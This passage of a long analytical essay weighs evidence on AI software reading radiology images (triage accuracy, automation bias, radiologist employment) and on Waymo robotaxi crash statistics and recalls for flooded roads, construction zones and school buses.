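| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 61% | 97.6% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |

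The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films, but because nearly everybody was healthy, only one in a thousand of the films it reported as normal was abnormal. In Denmark, the software missed fewer than 1 percent of abnormal films, yet one in 13 of the films it reported as normal was abnormal. The review rated all of these studies except the Korean one at high risk of bias.

In their review, Vasilev and colleagues include their own Moscow study, in which three AI products sorted 54.8 percent of 575,549 preventive examinations as normal. They report 99.9 percent sensitivity and 100 percent specificity for the products. These figures are hard to believe because they depend on all 260,058 films that the software passed to doctors being truly abnormal. That would mean 45 percent of people at a preventive check-up had an abnormal film, while the review's introduction gives a range of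 1 to 20 percent. The number of misses is more informative. Doctors found abnormalities in 290 of the roughly 315,000 films sorted as normal, or about one in 1,100.

Two other studies indicate how serious the misses are. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), deep-learning software classified as normal, with high confidence, 20 percent of the films that British family doctors had requested. It was wrong about 36 of them, which the paper reports as an error rate of 0.77 percent of all films but which is about 4 percent of those the software called normal. Radiologists who audited the 36 errors considered none clinically significant. However, the software called only about 900 films normal, so a true rate of one serious error in 300 would still be compatible with finding none. A larger study, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates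 commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, found 15 clinically significant disagreements among 9,821 films that ChestLink reported as normal, or about one in 650.

Whether one in 650 is acceptable depends partly on how many serious findings radiologists miss. The Danish study in the table also tested ChestLink, and Diagnostic Imaging reported the comparison under the title *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The comparison favours the software because it could pass every doubtful film to a doctor. It passed on 309 of the 429 normal films as well as nearly all the abnormal ones. According to AuntMinnie, the other 120 normal films, which it could have reported alone, made up 7.8 percent of all the examinations. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*,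 which covers studies including the Danish one and gives specificity between 28 and 67 percent with sensitivity above 99 percent.

Nash and colleagues also point out that doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. An X-ray of an older patient with chronic lung disease may be normal for that patient, and studies differ on whether harmless variations count as normal. A report of "normal" may also be correct but inadequate. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing, but a program that receives only the image has no information about the patient's smoking or symptoms. A written rule that combined the result with the patient's history might help, and it could work with any image reader.

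Rare diseases are a harder problem for this software than for breast screening, because a normal report rules out every disease that a chest film can show. A study with a few thousand patients may include no cases of many of these diseases. The published results for ChestLink and the Moscow products describe how the software sorted films but not how it works internally, so they are weak evidence about whether causal or symbolic parts are necessary.

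### Models that write reports or answer open questions

The systems described so far give a score or a label for a fixed task. Developers can choose the score at which the software raises an alarm, and count its errors by comparing its results with a biopsy or the judgment of a panel of radiologists. A model that writes a full report, or a general-purpose chatbot that can discuss any scan, is harder to test. It may describe one finding correctly, overlook another and invent a third, so researchers usually ask experts to judge the text.

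ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of stored X-rays in which 88.4 percent of the AI's reports met the standard criterion for acceptability, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports. Fewer of the AI's reports than the radiologists' were usable without revision. The AI detected more of the abnormalities that needed referral but raised more false alarms, and most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think its reports were reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

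An earlier chest X-ray model did worse. In *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists rated 72.7 percent of the model's reports acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 84.0 percent of the original human-written reports. They judged 22 percent of the model's reports and 12 percent of the originals unacceptable. The 12 percent shows that human reports are an imperfect standard, but strict judging alone does not explain the model's higher failure rate, because the radiologists judged both sets of reports.

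The evidence for general-purpose models is weaker. GPT-5 kept most of its score on published medical cases without seeing the images. Two radiologists outscored the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, but the questions were simple ones about single findings. Neither result shows how a leading general-purpose model compares with radiologists on difficult scans. A study of that would need to give both the same unpublished images, without answer options, and include enough cases of rare diseases to affect the scores.

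The best-known randomised trial of a general-purpose model in diagnosis used written cases, with no images for the model to read. Sánchez describes how 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through the cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model is now several generations old, but the trial's most interesting result is that doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that outscored them.

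### How the errors of radiologists and machines combine

In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Langlotz uses a hypothetical example to explain why a more accurate AI tool would not make radiologists redundant. If the tool found 95 percent of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists found 90 percent, radiologists would still find some of the 5 percent that the tool missed.

How many nodules an AI and a radiologist find together depends on whether they miss the same ones. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. If the team acts on every nodule that either finds, it misses only those that both miss. If the radiologist also misses a fraction c of the nodules the AI misses, the team detects a fraction 1 − 0.05c of all nodules.

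| How the errors overlap | Nodules that both miss | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist finds everything the AI misses (c = 0) | 0 | 100% |
| The errors are independent (c = 0.1) | 5 | 99.5% |
| The radiologist misses half of what the AI misses (c = 0.5) | 25 | 97.5% |
| The radiologist misses everything the AI misses (c = 1) | 50 | 95% |

In the last row, the radiologist adds nothing. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a nodule that is faint or hidden behind a rib is hard for both the radiologist and the machine to detect. Acting on every finding also adds the machine's false alarms to the radiologist's.

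The pair can even do worse than the AI alone. Suppose their errors are independent and the radiologist has the final say. The AI then finds 95 nodules that the radiologist overlooked. If the radiologist dismisses half of these as false alarms, the pair finds about 947 nodules, slightly fewer than the 950 that the AI finds by itself. Something similar may have happened in the GPT-4 trial. The researchers suggested that doctors had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test this.

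Breast screening provides some data on overlap. In PRAIM's control group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers, 2 percent of the group's total, in examinations that the program had tagged as normal. A Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms produced a similar figure. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that leaving low-risk examinations out of part of the reading could cut radiologists' work by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening.

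The program also finds cancers that people overlook. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers that appeared after a negative screening. An AI model marked the right place in 16 of them. In another 11 it gave a raised risk score but marked the wrong place, so counting scores alone would have put the number detected at 27.

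None of these figures shows how many cancers both readers miss, because those cancers remain unknown until symptoms or a later examination reveal them. The interval-cancer rate in MASAI is a useful endpoint because it includes cancers missed by both readers that appear within two years.

AI and radiologists work best together when each handles the cases they are good at. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of stored mammograms in which the AI decided the clear cases and radiologists decided the uncertain ones, which worked better than either alone. They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal in PRAIM, the gain in detection would have been 16.7 percent instead of 17.6, and 15 percent fewer women would have been called back than in the control group. Skipping these examinations would therefore have missed few cancers, assuming that radiologists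 read the others in the same way.

### How over-reliance arises

Langlotz's calculation treats the radiologist's errors as fixed, but seeing the AI's answer can change them. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong answer against one's own judgement. A related failure, automation complacency, is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Sánchez describes an experiment that shows how quickly the first can develop. Researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct; 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very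 experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

The danger is probably smaller in practice than in this experiment. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The problem is also not limited to advice from machines. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

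Complacency matters more for Langlotz's example because it affects the nodules that the AI misses, which the radiologist is there to catch. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. If the same rates applied to Langlotz's nodules, the combined detection rate would fall from 98.6 to 97.0 percent, and the number of nodules that both missed would double. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

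PRAIM may show the same effect. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations in the control group but only 1.3 in the AI group. The tag may have made them less watchful. But the figures are unadjusted, so the gap may also reflect differences between the radiologists who chose the AI viewer and those who did not.

One remedy is to have radiologists read an image before they see the AI's assessment. In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so it could not influence the first reading. The "normal" tag was visible from the start, so it could. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, suggests letting trainees read each image by themselves first. Hospitals can also monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the software. Nina Kottler, an executive at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that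 a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95 percent accurate is trusting it too much. She also wants tools to show a confidence level for each case, though this helps only if that level is reliable.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

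Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to check its output. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on live video. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But at four Polish centres, after such software became routine, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the decline. Wu worries more about trainees who use AI from the beginning and may never learn to recognise disease without it. Radiologists trained this way could miss the same nodules that the AI misses.

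## Why are there still radiologists?

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, American hospitals are short of radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing the economist Christoph Herpfer, that their number has grown by about 10 percent in that time. Caseloads have grown faster, rising by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. The average salary rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026, a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Training places reached a record 1,208 in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Knowable Magazine cites a projection that the profession will grow by at least 26 percent over the next three decades.

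The supply of software has grown much faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale (*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Lee and Youn counted 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025, 331 of them from that year (*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,094, or 76.5 percent, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, puts the total at 1,614 after the FDA's update of 4 September 2026, with about the same share for radiology.

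These counts are a poor guide to what the software can do. A new version of an old product can appear as a separate entry, and 96 percent of the devices came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and Youn also warn that authorisation does not mean adoption. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all.

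### Why the software has not taken the jobs

There are still radiologists partly because the software covers only some of their work. Mousa reports that about 60 percent of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but those conditions make up a minority of American imaging. Spine, thyroid and blood-vessel imaging have few products, partly because developers lack labelled examples. A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it is used at a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks on the image.

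Not all of these limits suggest that the software needs to reason. With enough labelled thyroid scans, developers could build thyroid tools by the ordinary method. The staples example fits Marcus's argument better, since a doctor who knows about the operation can work out where the streaks come from. But adding images with staples to the training data might fix that error.

Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking orders for scans. That figure is old, though, and doesn't fit every radiologist. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded the software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he had worked night shifts for a decade, reading 150 to 200 imaging studies per shift.

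The other duties alone cannot explain the growth in jobs. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital with 100 radiologists would need only 64. The other 36 would keep their jobs only if the number of scans rose, as it did when hospitals switched from film to digital images. After Vancouver General Hospital made the switch in the early 2000s, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper or faster, people may use so much more of it that the total work increases.

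Suppose radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading scans, software makes them p times as fast at it, and the number of scans grows by a factor of d. If their other duties grow in proportion to the scans, a hospital needs roughly 100 × d × (0.64 + 0.36/p) radiologists for every 100 it had before.

| What the software does | Same number of scans | 25% more scans | 60% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|
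| Doubles reading speed | 82 | 103 | 131 |
| Does all the reading | 64 | 80 | 102 |

In the bottom right cell, the machine never needs a radiologist's help with an image, yet the hospital employs more radiologists than before. Teaching and some other duties would probably grow more slowly than the number of scans, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

The evidence that AI has caused such a boom is weaker than the evidence that digital images did. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage also increase demand. If faster reading were the main cause, patients should be getting their results sooner, as they did after digitisation. But Aidoc (2026), which sells imaging AI, cites a study in which the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Some of the extra work may come from the software's mistakes. The Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón told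 Xataka that AI creates more work than it saves, because it flags harmless features, such as a nipple on a chest X-ray, as possible tumours, which can lead to more tests.

Finally, American rules and contracts favour keeping a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The FDA also sets stricter requirements for autonomous software than for tools that assist a doctor. Mousa explains that the maker must show that the program will reject blurred images, unusual scanners and any case outside its competence. Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Many of their contracts now cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

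The rules explain why a physician signs every report, but not why hospitals want more physicians than before, since one radiologist could in principle sign many more reports an hour. "Regulation" and "the AI is not good enough" are also partly the same explanation, because the FDA requires programs to recognise unsuitable images in response to a known weakness of neural networks.

### The proposal in New York

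In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said on a panel that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he proposed having software read breast-screening images first and radiologists check only those it marks as abnormal. He asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel whether there was any reason not to push for a change in New York's rules.

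David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital network, told the same audience that its AI was "actually better than human beings" and that a negative result was wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the quotation to Katz.) That figure is good, since a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about 60 times in 10,000 at the cancer rates in the German screening study. It is also close to the German rate for examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Lubarsky later complained that people had misrepresented him. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he said he had meant only low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan.

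Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately injure and kill patients. That claim is too sweeping, because the audits of software that reports normal chest X-rays found some significant misses, but at a rate that a hospital could reasonably weigh against its radiologists' own.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, thinks the technology is not ready. In a conference talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he also made a budget argument against replacing radiologists that would hold even if the software were perfect. Their labour accounts for less than 1 percent of the county's $9.2 billion health budget, so replacing all of them would not close a projected deficit of $1.2 billion.

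Others expect the job to change. *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that Nicholas Galante, a radiologist in Texas, hopes for more time with difficult cases and patients. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School says that AI still makes critical errors. He compares radiology to flying, where aircraft can take off and land almost by themselves but still carry two pilots, and says he would choose the human backup even if he knew the data. If many patients feel the same way, hospitals will keep radiologists for reassurance as well as accuracy. Hu (2026), a radiology resident who has also worked as an AI engineer for ten years, expects physicians to remain central for another 10 to 20 years.

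### Where software may read images alone

The first autonomous diagnostic AI in the United States came from outside radiology. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. Its maker accepts liability for the program's errors if the clinic has followed the FDA's conditions, so the insurance problem can be solved. The FDA has moved more cautiously in radiology. In June 2026 it gave Aidoc's program for drafting chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development but does not allow the company to sell the program. A clinician would still approve each report.

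Europe has gone further. ChestLink obtained its clearance for normal chest X-rays in 2022, according to the news report *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In October 2025, Vara, whose software German radiologists used in the PRAIM study, obtained a certificate for AI that acts as an independent second reader of mammograms. Another certificate, received in September 2026, allows the software to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. If a site's detection rate or other measurements move outside set limits, a monitoring program returns the site to full human reading.

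The certificate does not require screening programmes to adopt the software, and national guidelines will determine where it can be used. The main published evidence for the software also comes from PRAIM, which studied a different arrangement in which radiologists read every examination. The American radiologist Amy Patel asks whether such evidence is strong enough to justify removing a human reader (Hall, 2026, *The Reading Room Podcast*).

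Vara's certificate shows that, at least for normal mammograms, European law does not fully forbid AI to replace radiologists or make clinical decisions autonomously, although a Spanish radiologist told Xataka that it does. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but for medical devices this requirement applies only from August 2028. Vara presents its monitoring program as a way to meet it.

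### What the survival of the jobs shows about AI

Marcus's remark that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine supports his case only if hospitals would have dismissed radiologists once the machines read well enough, which we have little reason to believe. The law may forbid it, the savings may be small, and the bottom row of the table shows that growing demand could keep radiologists employed even if a machine read perfectly. Software can also replace some radiologists without any dismissals if hospitals use it instead of filling vacancies.

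Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a sense of how weak the inference is. Call "enough" the hypothesis that pattern recognition can do the reading, and "not enough" its opposite. Then

odds of "not enough" after the evidence = odds before × P(jobs survive | not enough) / P(jobs survive | enough)

The survival of radiologists' jobs is only weak evidence that pattern recognition is not enough if those jobs would probably have survived anyway. Suppose the jobs were certain to survive if pattern recognition was not enough, and had an 80 percent chance of surviving if it was. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that pattern recognition was not enough would be 56 percent confident after seeing the jobs survive. If the chance were 20 percent instead of 80, their confidence would rise to 83 percent, but that assumes hospitals would probably have dismissed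 radiologists within a decade despite the payment rules, the insurers and the rising caseload.

Falling employment would be equally weak evidence that AI had become good enough. Hospitals adopt poor technology when somebody pays for it, as they did with earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, and radiologists earned an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

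Radiologists' pay can mislead in the same way. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist in Pittsburgh, told Hall that many of her colleagues are now paid by the volume of work they do, much of it routine screening. If software took over the easy mammograms, their incomes could fall sharply even if it could not read the difficult ones.

### How Hinton has revised his forecast

Hinton has corrected himself twice. In May 2025 he said that he had meant only image analysis, and that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most of the reading, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He explained his reasons more fully in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not allowed for elastic demand, meaning that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the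 profession on one former student, a doctor who did not much like people and had found a job in which he only interpreted scans.

Hinton's 2026 forecast of what AI will do is bolder than his 2025 forecast. He now expects AI to read nearly all scans in the end, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases", because the software can learn from far more images than any person will ever see. Those tricky cases are the ones Marcus worries about. Hinton gave no date for the change and said he did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists than today.

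## How safe are driverless cars, and where do they still fail?

A radiologist can overrule the software before it harms a patient, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the only American operator that publishes how many miles its cars travel without a driver. The total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

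| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published differences. Waymo reports a 94.82 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 55 fewer crashes. The expected number is therefore 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58, and the observed number is 58 − 55 = 3. The figures for each city imply that two of these crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

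All of these counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The gap between actual and expected crashes is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It is much narrower for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published table does not show how often the Waymo hit the car ahead and how often another car hit the Waymo.

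### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The crash figures for Waymo and for human drivers come from different records. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators of automated cars to report their crashes, and Waymo's reports include many trivial ones. In 41 percent of its collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. People seldom call the police about such minor collisions. Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments, which appear more reliably in both records. It takes the human figures from police reports and state estimates of distance driven.

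It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles all vehicles drove would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The next step adjusts for location, because people crash more often in dense districts. If w₁ is the share of Waymo's miles in the first district and r₁ is the human crash rate there, and so on for the others, the benchmark is

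w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The human benchmark is weighted by where the fleet drives. If, for example, people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, a fleet that does half its driving downtown gets a benchmark of 4, even if the city's own drivers average 2.8 because they do only a fifth of theirs there. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the overall result depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious-injury crashes. The conclusion still holds without that city, since Waymo had one such crash in the other four areas, against about 25 expected.

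Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. If it does this in the usual way, by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if anything those comparisons make human drivers look safer than they are.

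Other limits of the comparison are harder to correct. Waymo chose the method and did the calculations. The comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical test. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the human benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. If a Waymo causes two other cars to collide but nothing touches it, the crash does not count. The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so there is no comparable crash rate for them.

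Waymo's cars are newer than most, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re suggests that this explains little of their better safety record. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

### Peer review and an independent analysis

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in a peer-reviewed journal. They divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent. Peer reviewers checked the method, but the researchers are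 not independent of the company.

For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own review of the crash reports that all operators filed from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates, incidents that were not real crashes, and incidents that happened with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes on public roads. It then kept only the 22 percent that it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

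The weakest point of this analysis is that the researchers had to judge which crashes people would report. But the 68 percent reduction was from about 200 expected crashes, so they would have had to overlook two reportable Waymo crashes for each one they counted to erase the difference. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90 percent fewer injury crashes, and minor crashes probably explain part of the difference between the two results. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

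### How much three crashes can show

Three is a small number, and the same cars on the same streets could by luck have had one serious crash or six. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is e^(−λ)·λᵏ/k!, where λ is the average number for that distance. This is the Poisson distribution. A 95 percent confidence interval contains the values of λ for which a count of three would not be surprisingly low or surprisingly high. The upper end is the solution of

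e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

which is about 8.8. The same reasoning in the other direction gives 0.6 for the lower end. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate at between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent. Chance alone is therefore a very poor explanation of the result.

Missing records could matter more than chance. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the status as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. If six crashes of unknown status were serious, the total would be nine and the reduction would fall to 84 percent, still a large one. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January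 2026. Waymo's figures show no serious-injury crash in the Los Angeles area through June, so this crash presumably either fell below the threshold or remained unconfirmed.

### How many miles it would take to show fewer deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A calculation called the rule of three shows how far a fleet must drive. If a fleet averages r fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in n miles, researchers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 3/n.

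Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for all roads. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives a required distance of 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. Each fatal crash in the record increases the required distance, whoever caused it.

| Fatal crashes so far | Highest average number consistent with that count | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
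|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 million |

If the human rate on Waymo's streets is only half as high, all these distances double. A much safer fleet could also fail the test, because even with a true rate one-fifth of the human one, it would have only a 55 percent chance (e^(−0.6)) of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

In the meantime, Waymo relies on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because the software will seldom start the kind of crash that a speeding or drunk driver does.

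### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be impassable, and continued at reduced speed. This is Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that manufacturers must file when they recall vehicles. The form omits what happened next, but the Washington Times (2026) reports that the car was in San Antonio and that the flood swept it away.

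The software detected the possible danger, so perception worked at least in part, though it may have misjudged the depth. The more obvious failure was in dealing with the consequences, because slowing down helps on a slippery road but does little against water deep enough to carry a car. A simple rule against entering water of unknown depth would also have stopped the car, without any understanding of floods. Waymo described the defect as one that occurs on faster roads, which may mean the software was weighing the flood against the danger of stopping in traffic. The form neither confirms this nor rules it out, and the box for the cause of the defect is empty.

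Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an immediate remedy, it used weather limits and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood, but these measures did not change how a car responds to water. NHTSA asked the company to describe the final remedy, which was still under development.

### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. A passenger who went through a construction zone that month told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the car sped up while police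 were visible in the distance.

By Waymo's description, the Phoenix events were failures of perception. For the Bay Area events, the company says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise the cones as a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises them but drives through to avoid a merging truck has its priorities wrong. The filing does not show how many of the seven cars made each error, and the box for the cause is empty here too.

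Waymo updated the software in June to improve recognition, give construction zones more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a later recall and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

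California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The company then suspended freeway trips in other states as well. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. In November it recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles while it worked on another remedy.

### Stopped school buses

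American drivers must usually stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for such buses but then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation of any of these failures, although its box for the cause is again blank.

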